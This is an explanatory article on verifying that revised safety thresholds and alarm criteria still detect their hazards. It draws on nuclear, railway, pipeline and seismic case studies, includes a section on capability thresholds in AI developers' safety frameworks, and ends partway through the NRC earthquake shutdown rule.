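# Checking that a revised safety threshold or alarm criterion still detects its hazard

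## What an alarm criterion does and what a revision changes

Many dangerous systems run under rules that set when a person or a machine must act. A nuclear reactor shuts down when the water in its steam generators falls too low. A cockpit warning sounds when an aircraft comes too close to the ground. A railway dispatcher stops a train when a trackside sensor reports an overheated bearing, and a pipeline controller closes valves when pressure readings suggest a leak. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have written similar rules for their own models, under which they must strengthen the safeguards on a model once it can do certain dangerous work.

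Rules like these sometimes require action when nothing is wrong, so the people who work under them want to change them. A change that removes the false alarms may also remove the real warnings. The alarms after the change often look much the same either way, so a revised rule needs a separate check that it still detects the danger.

### From hazard to action

A hazard is the dangerous condition that a criterion is meant to detect. Operators can rarely observe it directly and in time, so they measure an indicator, a quantity that tends to change when the hazard is present. The threshold is the value of the indicator, or in some fields a described level of capability, at which somebody must act. The criterion is the whole rule, which includes the indicator, the threshold, any extra conditions, and the places and times where the rule applies.

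The steam generators of a nuclear plant give a physical example. They carry heat away from the reactor core, and the hazard is that the core can overheat if they lose their water. The indicator is the water level that instruments report, and the threshold is a value of that level, called a setpoint, which engineers choose. When the reading drops below the setpoint, the protection system shuts down, or "trips", the reactor. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to choose setpoints that protect their safety limits and to maintain the instruments so that they keep working as required. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, an NRC regulatory guide, describes an acceptable way to do both.

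Such a chain can break without anyone noticing. ISA (2000), a professional society of instrument engineers, reports in its standard on nuclear setpoints that some plants had chosen setpoints equal to the permitted limit, with no apparent margin for instrument error. Others had placed the setpoint so near the end of the instrument's range that drift, a slow shift in the instrument, carried it beyond the range, and the trip could no longer work. A trip in that condition never produces a false alarm, so anyone who judged it by false alarms alone would miss the fault. The problem was serious enough that the society set up a committee on it in 1975.

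An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy that links levels of model capability to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The research organisation METR first proposed such policies, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, sets two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, as *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records the first Critical designation, for a model that can find unknown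 security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, given the right tools and access. Laws have begun to rely on such documents. For example, OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The developer still writes the criterion, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Revisions are also frequent, with Anthropic issuing nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

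The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons that follows the same chain from hazard to action. The hazard is a model that gives real help to people who want to make such weapons. The threshold is stated in words: a model crosses it if the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The action is to apply protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3. They include classifiers (separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security measures to prevent theft of the model.

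The indicator is the difficult part here because no instrument measures "significant help". Developers instead use evaluations, which are tests whose results they take as evidence of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI describes its procedure in more detail. Before deployment, it runs evaluations that measure proxies for the risk, and it fixes in advance the scores that would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. A low score can help rule out the capability, but because a high score does not prove that the model has it, OpenAI adds tests by human experts and outside evaluators before making an overall judgement.

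An AI capability criterion has two thresholds, a test score and the described capability that the score is meant to indicate, and a revision can change either. Unlike a water gauge reading, a model's test score may later improve with better prompting or tools, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### What the alarm log leaves out

An alarm criterion can fire when the hazard is absent, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when the hazard is present, which is a missed detection. The detection rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real hazards on which the criterion fires. The false-alarm rate is the share of hazard-free checks on which it fires. This rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which can be very different.

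Suppose that an operator makes 10,000 checks and that the hazard is present in 10 of them. The old criterion has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. On average, it detects 9.5 of the 10 hazards and raises 999 false alarms on the 9,990 hazard-free checks. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, although the criterion is right on nine out of ten hazard-free checks. This happens because the hazard is so rare that even a small error rate on the harmless checks produces far more false alarms than true detections.

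The operator considers two revisions. Revision A keeps the indicator and raises the threshold, so only more extreme readings set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate falls to 1 per cent and the detection rate to 70 per cent. Revision B uses a better indicator, which also lowers the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent but keeps the detection rate at 95 per cent.

| Criterion | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
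|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9.5 | 0.5 | 999 | 1,008.5 | 0.9% |
| Revision A | 7 | 3 | 99.9 | 106.9 | 6.5% |
| Revision B | 9.5 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 | 8.7% |

Revisions A and B both remove about nine tenths of the alarms, leaving roughly 107 in the log under A and 109 under B. Counts of that size vary by about ten in either direction by chance, so this difference is too small to distinguish the two revisions. But A misses six times as many hazards as B, and the operator cannot see this in the log because missed hazards are not recorded there.

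Investigating every alarm would not reliably distinguish A from B. Under A, investigators would confirm about seven real hazards instead of the previous nine or ten, and they could easily attribute the drop to a quiet year. To tell the two apart, the operator has to learn when the hazard was present from an inspection, an accident, or a test that deliberately introduces the hazard or a stand-in for it.

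### The trade-off curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between catching hazards and avoiding false alarms. To draw one, an analyst tries every possible threshold for one indicator and plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for each. The method dates from the Second World War, when analysts used it to assess how well radar equipment distinguished enemy planes from noise.

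Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, explain the curve with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors can detect it, imperfectly, by measuring the fluid pressure in the eye. In their invented population, readings between 10 and 40 occur in both healthy and diseased eyes. A threshold of 20 detects 90 per cent of the people with glaucoma and wrongly flags 50 per cent of the healthy ones. A threshold of 35 wrongly flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of the sick. A threshold of 10 detects virtually every case but wrongly flags a great many healthy people. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the two groups' readings overlap.

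A better indicator has less overlap, and its curve bows further towards the corner where detection is complete and there are no false alarms. The area under the curve measures this, and is 0.5 for a coin toss, 1 for a perfect test, and 0.85 for eye pressure in the glaucoma example. Swets and colleagues also compare ways of judging whether a prostate cancer has advanced. The patient's age alone is one possible indicator, and a blood test, a grading of the tumour tissue and a magnetic resonance scan each add information. Combining all four gave the best curve.

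Revision A moves along the old curve, while revision B moves to a better one. A short calculation makes the difference visible. Assume that the indicator's readings follow a bell curve when the hazard is absent and another bell curve, equally wide but shifted upwards, when it is present. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

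where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the old criterion this gives 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. For revision A it gives 0.524 + 2.326, or 2.85, which is nearly the same separation. All that A has done is to shift the threshold from 1.28 to 2.33 standard deviations above the hazard-free average. For revision B the figure is 3.97, a gain of a full standard deviation.

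On the same assumptions, the area under the curve rises only from about 0.98 to 0.998, although B produces a tenth as many false alarms at the same detection rate. For rare hazards, the part of the curve near a false-alarm rate of zero matters much more than the total area.

Moving along the curve can be justified. Compared with the old criterion, revision A prevents about 899 false alarms and adds 2.5 missed hazards, so it is worthwhile if a missed hazard does less harm than about 360 false alarms. That might be true of a minor fault in a lift, but it is not true of damage to a reactor core. Revision B is better than the old criterion whatever the relative harm of missed hazards and false alarms, provided the new indicator is not too expensive.

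Swets and colleagues give the general rule that a threshold should be lenient when the condition is common or finding it brings a large benefit, and strict when the condition is rare or false alarms do serious harm. A threshold suited to one use may therefore be wrong for another, and their example is the HIV blood test. Laboratories first set its thresholds to screen donated blood, where a false positive wasted one pint, and then kept the same thresholds for diagnosing people, for whom a false positive meant fear and further testing. OpenAI leans towards leniency when it treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it cannot rule that out. A developer that follows this policy should expect some false alarms and not count every one as a defect.

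### The case for revising at all

Even when a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm, a noisy criterion may need revising, because people do not answer every alarm. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss and colleagues, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. Probability matching means that people answer alarms about as often as they expect them to be real.

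This changes how the criteria rank in the example of 10,000 checks. If operators answered alarms in exact proportion to the share that are real, they would act on fewer than 0.1 of the 10 hazards under the old criterion, about 0.5 under revision A and about 0.8 under revision B. Revision A would therefore lead to action on five times as many hazards as the old criterion, even though it detects fewer. These figures are only illustrative. The experiment tested students at a computer, not reactor operators, and did not include alarms that are true less than one time in a hundred. The effect is also smaller where people can quickly check whether an alarm is valid, and it doesn't apply to an automatic trip unless frustrated staff switch the trip off. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, because a high detection rate is of little use if nobody responds to the alarms.

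Swets and colleagues write that cockpit alarms went off too often because their sensors were only moderately accurate and their thresholds were fairly lenient. Pilots hesitated to act on the alarms because an unnecessary manoeuvre can be disruptive, and there was concern that they would ignore a real emergency or respond to it slowly. At the time, no one required manufacturers to consider the false-alarm rate when they chose a threshold.

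Acting on a false alarm also causes losses. An airline that grounds a sound aircraft over a suspected wing crack loses income and strands passengers. Because cracked wings are rare, a threshold that triggers easily would ground so many sound aircraft as to be unworkable, even though a single missed crack may kill everyone on board. A reactor that trips needlessly stops producing electricity. For AI developers, a false alarm delays releases and leads to safeguards that use resources. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A developer bears these burdens whether or not the model is dangerous, and if it turns out not to be, the pressure to revise the criterion will be strong.

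### Five kinds of revision

A revision can move a criterion's threshold, replace its indicator, add a condition, exclude some cases, or weaken the action it triggers. These changes affect detection differently, and many revisions combine several of them.

Raising the threshold is the easiest revision. It needs no new instrument or theory of the hazard, and it reliably reduces the number of alarms. But it doesn't make the indicator any better at distinguishing hazard from no hazard, so the revised criterion will also miss some real hazards unless they all produced readings well above the old threshold.

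Replacing the indicator is the only change of the five that can raise the detection rate and lower the false-alarm rate together. It can also make both worse, because the people who propose a new indicator usually have less experience with it than with the old one. AI developers replace indicators whenever they change their evaluations. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that in 2024 it replaced the placeholder tasks its policy had named for testing whether models could work autonomously. The stated level, tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, stayed the same, so a reader who checked only the threshold would have missed the change. Anthropic believed that the new tasks gave a stronger assessment of that level.

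When a revision adds a condition, the alarm fires only if both the original condition and the new one are met. In HIV screening, for example, the laboratory follows a positive result on the simple antibody test with a different, more sophisticated test, and the result counts as positive only if the second test is positive too. The revised American rule on shutting down nuclear plants after an earthquake likewise requires a second measure of the shaking. If the operator in the worked example adds a second test, as good as the old criterion and with independent errors, a false alarm occurs only when both tests are wrong, so the false alarm rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.10). Both tests must also detect a real hazard, so the detection rate falls from 95 to about 90 per cent (0.95 × 0.95). About one hazard in ten is then missed, twice as many as under revision B and a third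 as many as under revision A. Independence is a strong assumption, and if the same harmless events trigger both tests, the second test removes few false alarms. An added condition can never raise the detection rate, because anything that triggers the new criterion would also have triggered the old one.

Exclusions remove certain places, times or causes from a criterion's scope. They are reasonable where the alarms from the excluded cases are all false, but any hazards missed because of an exclusion don't count towards the detection rate within that scope. If 3 of the 10 hazards in the example fall in an excluded area, the criterion still detects 95 per cent of the hazards within its scope, and its owner can truthfully report that figure. Over all 10 hazards, the detection rate has dropped to 66.5 per cent. OpenAI made an exclusion in 2025, when it moved the risk of persuasion from the Preparedness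 Framework to its rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. After that, no evidence about a model's persuasive power could cross a threshold under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's later governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but it has no settled levels for that risk and favours monitoring after release over testing before it.

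Weakening the required action does not change either error rate, because the criterion still fires on the same cases. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the option to do this if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic made a similar change through a footnote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in May 2025. The same models would have crossed the capability thresholds and required the ASL-3 security standard, but Anthropic narrowed what the standard had to withstand. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, and it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

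## Finding out whether recurring alarms are really false

All of these revisions depend on the removed alarms being false, so somebody has to check that they are before changing the criterion. Staff who live with a recurring alarm usually have a harmless explanation for it, such as a leaking joint, an unreliable circuit or a pipe that has not filled yet. They came to accept that explanation because it is often right, but it may still be wrong for the few alarms that the hazard causes.

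Staff can test a harmless explanation for a recurring alarm by asking four questions. Has anyone found the cause, or do staff only presume it because it would explain the alarm? Has anyone confirmed it physically, by opening, sampling or measuring the part they blame? Does the alarm stop when somebody removes the cause? Could the harmless cause and the hazard produce the same signal, or be present together? If so, finding the harmless cause does not rule out the hazard, and staff need a separate test for the hazard.

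### Davis-Besse: a leak that hid another leak

In 2002, the company FirstEnergy ran the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. The lid of the station's reactor vessel is called the head, and control rods enter through metal tubes in it called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps to control the reactor. The regulator, the NRC, explains that heat and pressure can crack some of the alloys in a reactor. Water then seeps out and evaporates, leaving behind boric acid, which corrodes the head under the right conditions. Between 6 and 10 March 2002, FirstEnergy told the NRC that it had found a large cavity in the head beside one of the nozzles, according to a letter from the NRC (2002) to the company.

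No instrument at Davis-Besse measured corrosion of the reactor vessel head, but there were indirect signs. An NRC brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, lists boric acid and fine corrosion particles that clogged the filters of radiation monitors, deposits on the fins of air coolers, and large deposits on the head. Staff treated these as maintenance problems. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that FirstEnergy saw boric acid on the head during a shutdown in 1998 but took no action because it blamed a leaking flange (a bolted joint). The same diagnosis led the company to misjudge the filters. They normally needed changing once a month, but by June 1999 staff were changing them more often.

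Inspecting the flange would not have exposed the mistake. A company spokesman later said that some of the leakage probably did come from there, so an inspector might have found a leak and looked no further. A flange leak would not have ruled out a nozzle leak, because the same water runs through both and leaves the same deposit. Boric acid in a filter shows only that coolant has escaped somewhere, whereas corrosion particles show that metal is also corroding. The particles might have come from other metal in the building, so they did not prove that the head was corroding, but they gave the plant a reason to clean the head completely and look at the bare metal around each nozzle.

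Analysing a used filter would have cost very little. Inspecting the head was a bigger job, possible only with the reactor shut down, but staff were already cleaning it during refuelling. In the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), a set of preliminary working notes from August 2002 and not formal findings, investigators wrote that several people had taken part in the cleaning without raising any issue, and that a former vice-president had not seen boric acid on the head as important. They added that the plant's programme against boric acid corrosion did not cover the head until May 2002, two months after the discovery. The regulator had also missed the sign. A report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, includes a picture of rust and boric acid on the head that the NRC's resident inspector saw during the 2000 refuelling shutdown.

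### Fort Totten: 8,000 alarms a week

The Washington Metro keeps its trains apart with about 3,000 track circuits, each covering one section of track. A transmitter sends a signal into the rails at one end of the section, and a receiver picks it up at the other. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the signal. When the receiver loses the signal, the control system treats the section as occupied and slows or stops the train behind.

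On 22 June 2009, near Fort Totten station, track circuit B2-304 indicated that its section was empty while a train was standing in it. The control system instructed the next train to accelerate to 55 miles per hour, and it hit the standing train, killing nine people. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), stray oscillation in the circuit's electronics had imitated the track signal, so the receiver behaved as if no train were there.

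The Metro's computer could detect such failures. It raised a "failed vacant" alarm when a circuit seemed empty although a train should have been on it, and a "failed occupied" alarm when a circuit seemed occupied with no train nearby. Controllers received about 3,000 failed vacant and 5,000 failed occupied alarms each week, or one roughly every 75 seconds. Many came from "bobbing", in which a circuit flickers between occupied and vacant with no train present. Bobbing delays traffic but errs on the side of safety. Because it set off both alarms in cascades, the Metro classed both as minor, and the computer deleted any minor alarm that nobody had acknowledged within 60 seconds. In effect, neither alarm required controllers to do anything. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to know of the coming collision.

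Technicians had a better chance of finding the fault because they were working on the circuit itself. B2-304 had bobbed intermittently since December 2007. On 17 June 2009 a crew replaced the part that feeds the signal into the rails, and had to raise the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent to make the circuit work. It was still bobbing when they finished. They watched two trains pass and believed that the circuit had detected both, although the recorded data show that it missed the first. That day or the next (the NTSB gives both dates), a maintenance crew tested the circuit by laying a shunt, a device that imitates a train's wheels, across the rails near the transmitter. The circuit detected it. The bobbing then stopped by itself, so they considered the circuit safe and did not report it. For five days the circuit missed almost every train. Most rolled on into the next section, where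 the system detected them again, but on 22 June a slow train stopped inside B2-304.

The crews needed to check whether a bobbing circuit was also failing to detect trains, which they could have done by placing a shunt in the middle of the section. When investigators put one there after the collision, B2-304 failed to detect it. The Metro had ordered this test in June 2005, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew of the order. The test would only have required crews to place a tool they already had at one more point on the track. Running trains without a circuit that has failed the test is a greater burden. *Railroad Accident Brief*, which covers another Metro incident, describes a faulty circuit at which every train had to stop and get permission by radio to continue. One supervisor told the Fort Totten investigators that "the mentality now is move trains".

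A circuit on the opposite track, B1-245, shows how a repair can appear to confirm a diagnosis. It began losing trains after a crew replaced a part in December 2007. Over the next 16 months, crews put the old part back, replaced the one at the other end after engineers judged it defective, and later replaced both again. Each time they adjusted the circuit and recorded it as verified, but it kept losing trains. The losses stopped only in August 2009, when new electronic modules were installed. The Metro's computer already held the data that revealed this, along with a program for finding lost trains, which looked for circuits that reported a train's departure sooner than any train could have left. The program's developers had recommended running it once a month, but a Metro superintendent later found no records that anyone had done so.

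The Metro had built the program after two near-collisions in June 2005 near Rosslyn station, where one circuit failed to detect two trains in succession. Two train operators braked by hand and stopped an estimated 50 and 20 feet from the train ahead. Engineers suspected a short between two cables, but they saw no damage, and the circuit began to work when they cut the tie holding the cables together, so they could no longer test the idea. The Metro replaced every component, which fixed that circuit, but nobody knew which part had been at fault, so nobody knew to look for the same fault elsewhere. In 2009 investigators tested the old modules, which an engineer had kept in his office, and found oscillation like that at Fort Totten.

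The Metro could not have checked 8,000 alarms a week one by one, but about 100 circuits produced most of them. After the accident, it tested 1,482 circuits for oscillation in roughly two months. At that pace, technicians could have examined the worst hundred in less than a week. A survey in May 2009 would probably still have passed circuit B2-304, because investigators found no evidence that it was failing to detect trains just before the work of 17 June. Staff therefore have to repeat the diagnosis whenever somebody changes the equipment.

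### Marshall: a test that fed the leak

Leak alarms on oil pipelines have a familiar harmless cause, which operators call column separation. Where a pipe is not completely full, usually because the ground rises or falls, a bubble of vapour can separate two stretches of oil. This disturbs the pressure and flow that a leak detection system measures.

On 25 July 2010, the Canadian company Enbridge was shutting down Line 6B, a pipeline across Michigan, for a planned ten hours. At 5:58 p.m., in the last minute of the shutdown procedure, the pipe split near Marshall. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes three alarms that reached the operator at almost the same time: an invalid pressure reading, low pressure on the intake side of the Marshall pumping station, and the automatic shutdown of that station. Two cleared within five seconds and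 then came back. Staff attributed the alarms to the shutdown and to column separation.

The operators restarted the line at 4:04 the next morning and pumped for about an hour, then again at 7:20 for about half an hour. They thought more oil would get the flow going again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB report* (2012). Leak alarms continued, and shift changes added to the confusion. A supervisor had just approved a third start when a gas company worker telephoned at 11:17 a.m., more than 17 hours after the split, to report oil on the ground.

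Restarting the line was in effect a test of the column separation theory. If a bubble had caused the trouble, the new oil should have filled it and raised the pressure. Staff pumped in about 683,000 gallons and saw no rise. A pipe 30 inches across with quarter-inch walls holds about 187,000 gallons per mile, so the bubble would have had to be as large as more than three and a half miles of empty pipe. Staff also saw that much more oil was going in than coming out, but they attributed this to other causes, such as a closed station upstream and oil that had settled in low-lying stretches. If they had decided beforehand how much oil they would pump without a pressure rise before abandoning the theory, the first restart would probably have disproved it. The National Energy Board, the Canadian regulator, found that staff had not followed approved procedures.

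Restarting the line was also a bad test because it made the hazard worse, with the two restarts supplying 81 per cent of the oil that escaped. It would have been safer to keep the line shut and ask whether anyone had physically confirmed the bubble. The land around Marshall is nearly flat, which made column separation less likely there, though the ground rises by 100 feet about 13 miles further on. The split was about 0.6 mile past the pumping station, and Enbridge had a maintenance crew based in the town. Sending them out would have taken a few hours, and each extra hour of shutdown would have delayed about half a million gallons of oil. The crew might not have found the leak in a wetland at night, since firefighters responding to a 9:25 p.m. call about a smell could not find its source. But that call was evidence of a leak, and the control room could have learned of it by telephoning the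 county's emergency dispatcher before the first restart. Without the restarts, about 160,000 gallons would still have spilled, rather than the 843,000 that had cost more than $767 million to clean up by 2012.

### The limit of hindsight

Accident reports work back from a disaster to its warning signs. They leave out the times when staff gave the same explanation for those signs and were right, so the reports alone can't show how reliable the explanation was. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, pipeline safety expert Kuprewicz estimates that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. Line 6B had three column separations in the twelve months before it split, the latest about a month before. After Fort Totten, the Metro tested 1,482 circuits and found the same type of oscillation in 82, but only 8 had it strongly enough to need correction under the Metro's own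 limit. Before Davis-Besse, only two cases of boric acid corroding a reactor head had come to light, both in 1987, and *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* records that the discovery there surprised the regulator and the industry.

This makes some of the blame look too easy. The NTSB's chairwoman compared Enbridge's response to the Keystone Kops, the bungling policemen of silent films. The NTSB had been more careful in its Fort Totten investigation, where it asked what controllers could have known from their screens. It is fair to criticise people only for failing to ask a question they had reason to ask at the time. By that standard, the Metro as an organisation is most clearly at fault, because it had ordered the mid-section test four years earlier and had not made sure its technicians knew. During the Marshall spill, Enbridge's staff also had reason to ask, because they could see the pressure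 and the volumes. Davis-Besse is harder to judge. The NRC's task force called the damage preventable, but it blamed the plant, the industry and the NRC itself for not following up on experience elsewhere, a failure that no single person cleaning the reactor head could have corrected.

Checking recurring alarms can be worthwhile even when most of them are false. Suppose that one leak alarm in a hundred is real, as Kuprewicz estimates, and that one real leak in a hundred costs as much as the Marshall leak. The expected loss from ignoring an alarm is then about $77,000, which would pay for a telephone call and an inspection several times over. The first figure is one expert's rule of thumb and the second is invented, so the result is only a rough guide. It suggests making cheap checks on every recurring alarm and keeping expensive ones, such as shutting down a reactor to inspect it, for alarms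 that remain unexplained.

### A procedure for sorting recurring alarms

A recurring alarm may be false, it may be an early sign of the hazard, or it may be true but need no action because the condition it detects is too weak to do harm. The following steps distinguish these three cases.

1. Group the alarms by their source. For each source, write down the presumed cause and an observation that would prove it wrong.
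2. Test for the hazard directly, with a test that is known to detect it and does not make it worse. If the result is above a limit set beforehand, the alarm is an early sign of the hazard: act on it and leave the criterion alone. If the condition is present but below the limit, it is a true alarm that needs no action for now. Record the measurement and what would call for a new one.
3. If the test finds nothing, look for the presumed cause physically. If nobody can find it, treat the alarm as an early sign until somebody explains it.
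4. Remove the cause, changing one thing at a time, and repeat the test for the hazard. If the alarms stop and the test still finds nothing, they were false, and the criterion's owner can consider revising it. If they continue, go back to the first step, because there is another cause.

Even when recurring alarms are correctly diagnosed as false, the revision meant to stop them can be unsafe. At Guam, a change intended to stop nuisance altitude warnings also silenced a real one.

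The riskiest verdict is that a true alarm needs no action, because conditions can change after the measurement. The Metro set its limit for oscillation at 400 millivolts, which left 74 of the 82 affected circuits uncorrected. The NTSB called the remaining oscillation an unacceptable risk and recommended permanently removing all modules of that generation. In its tests, the Fort Totten modules failed to detect trains when the transmitter was at 55 per cent power, but not at 30 or 60 per cent. Technicians routinely changed that setting, so a circuit that passed one day could fail after the next adjustment.

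## The revised earthquake shutdown rule for nuclear plants

If an earthquake shakes a US nuclear plant harder than a level its designers chose, the operator must shut the plant down and inspect it. Some earthquakes exceed that level without doing any harm. In 1988 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, proposed a second test to exclude these harmless earthquakes, and the NRC later adopted it with changes. EPRI compared its explanation with records of past earthquakes and the damage they had done, whereas staff at Fort Totten and Marshall had explained alarms away without properly testing the explanation. EPRI also proposed a fixed formula and a numerical limit that others could test.

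### Harmless shaking above the design level

Plant designers work with two levels of earthquake shaking. The operating basis earthquake (OBE) is shaking they could reasonably expect at the site during the plant's working life, and the equipment needed for continued safe operation must keep working through it. The safe shutdown earthquake, which some plants call the design basis earthquake, is stronger, and after it the plant must still be able to shut down safely and contain its radioactivity. NRC's *Item B-50* explains that the OBE had to be at least half as strong as the safe shutdown earthquake. If the shaking exceeded the OBE, the operator had to shut down the plant and could restart it only after showing the regulator that the features needed for safe operation had suffered no functional damage. The rule therefore used ground motion as an indicator of the hazard, which is damage to the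 plant.

Engineers describe that motion with a response spectrum. They imagine simple oscillators standing on the ground, each with its own natural frequency, and calculate the highest acceleration each would reach during the earthquake. The spectrum is the curve of these accelerations, in units of g (the acceleration of gravity), against frequency. A plant has such a curve for its OBE, and engineers can compare the curve of a real earthquake with it.

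Acceleration alone is a poor guide to damage when the motion is high-frequency. A wall cracks when it bends too far, which depends on how far the ground moves as well as on its acceleration. At a peak acceleration of 0.3 g, ground that swings twice a second moves about 19 millimetres to each side, while ground that swings 20 times a second moves less than 0.2 millimetres. A small earthquake close to a plant can produce high-frequency motion that exceeds the design curve at those frequencies but hardly bends the buildings.

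Lee and Lee describe one such case in *An Experimental Study on Seismic Damage Indicator Considering CAV Concept*. In June 1999 a small earthquake in Korea shook a measuring station at an electricity substation about 8 kilometres from the epicentre. The motion exceeded the OBE spectrum of the country's nuclear plants at around 10 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), but nobody found any damage at the substation. They add that similar earthquakes had occurred in the United States.

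Such false alarms were rare but expensive. *Item B-50* put the chance of exceeding the OBE at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per plant per year, and the loss from an idle plant at $300,000 a day. When the NRC wrote *Item B-50*, the only American nuclear site to have recorded an exceedance was Humboldt Bay in California, in 1975, when the reactor was already shut for refuelling. Alarms this rare could not train staff to ignore them, as the Metro's 8,000 a week did, so the case for revising the rule rested on the money lost when plants shut down to comply with it.

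### Adding up the shaking

EPRI looked for a second measure that would separate damaging earthquakes from harmless ones. It compared several with past damage, including peak acceleration, as Abrahamson, Watson-Lamprey and colleagues (2006), in *Use of CAV in Determining Effects of Small Magnitude Earthquakes*, recount. The best match was cumulative absolute velocity (CAV), which adds up the acceleration over the whole record and ignores its direction:

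CAV = ∫ |a(t)| dt

Here a(t) is the acceleration at time t, and the integral covers the whole record. On a graph of acceleration against time, CAV is the total area between the curve and the zero line. Its unit is the g-second (g-s), so a constant acceleration of 0.1 g for two seconds gives 0.2 g-s.

If shaking follows a steady sine wave, its average absolute acceleration is 2/π, or about 0.64, of its peak. A jolt that peaks at 0.3 g and lasts half a second therefore gives 0.3 × 0.64 × 0.5, or about 0.10 g-s. A tremor that peaks at only 0.01 g but lasts 30 seconds gives 0.01 × 0.64 × 30, or about 0.19 g-s. The tremor scores about twice as high as the jolt, although its peak is only one-thirtieth as high.

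Reviewers of the 1988 proposal noticed this weakness, and EPRI's *Standardization of the cumulative absolute velocity* (1991) corrected it. The corrected method divides the record into one-second windows and counts only those in which the acceleration exceeds 0.025 g at some moment:

Standardised CAV = Σ H(pᵢ − 0.025) ∫ |a(t)| dt

Each integral covers one window, and the sum runs over all the windows. Here pᵢ is the peak acceleration in window i, and H is 0 when the bracket is negative and 1 otherwise. The 30-second tremor now scores zero because none of its windows reaches 0.025 g, while the jolt's score is unchanged.

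| Sine-wave shaking | CAV, 1988 formula (g-s) | Standardised CAV (g-s) | Above the 1991 limit of 0.16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 g for 30 seconds | 0.19 | 0 | No |
| 0.3 g for half a second | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.1 g for 3 seconds | 0.19 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 0.3 g for 2 seconds | 0.38 | 0.38 | Yes |

EPRI changed the limit together with the formula. According to Campbell and Bozorgnia, in *Use of Cumulative Absolute Velocity (CAV) in Damage Assessment*, a panel of experts set the limit at 0.30 g-s in 1988, and it was lowered to 0.16 g-s in 1991. The lower limit does not mean that the rule became almost twice as strict, because EPRI recalculated the same earthquake records with the new formula, which can never give a higher score than the old one, and moved the limit to match.

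The two versions are easy to confuse. In *Important Note regarding the OBE Exceedance Criteria in RG 1.166*, an email between NRC staff, Thomas (2011) gave the 1988 formula, without the windows, alongside the 1991 limit. Anyone who followed the email literally would have calculated a CAV above the limit for the weak tremor. The mistake can only make the limit easier to exceed, so it could cause false alarms but not missed detections.

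CAV excludes small nearby earthquakes mainly because their strong shaking is brief. Engineers often say, as Thomas does, that CAV is less sensitive to high-frequency motion, but its formula contains no frequency filter. Two sine waves with the same peak and duration have the same CAV, whether their frequency is 5 Hz or 20 Hz. For the same number of cycles, the higher frequency gives a lower CAV because the shaking ends sooner. Ten cycles at 0.3 g take two seconds at 5 Hz and give 0.38 g-s, but at 20 Hz they take half a second and give 0.10 g-s.

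### The two checks

The NRC adopted the idea in its 1997 Regulatory Guide 1.166. Under the guide, an earthquake exceeds the OBE only if it exceeds the limits in both of the following checks.

1. The spectrum check has two parts, and exceeding either is enough. Between 2 and 10 Hz, the response spectrum must exceed the plant's own OBE curve or 0.2 g, whichever is greater. Between 1 and 2 Hz, where the check uses velocity, the spectrum must exceed the plant's own value or 6 inches per second, whichever is greater.
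2. The CAV check requires a standardised CAV above 0.16 g-s.

For both checks, exceeding the limit in any one of the three directions of motion (two horizontal and one vertical) is enough. The instruments should be on open ground near the plant, called the free field, because buildings alter the motion.

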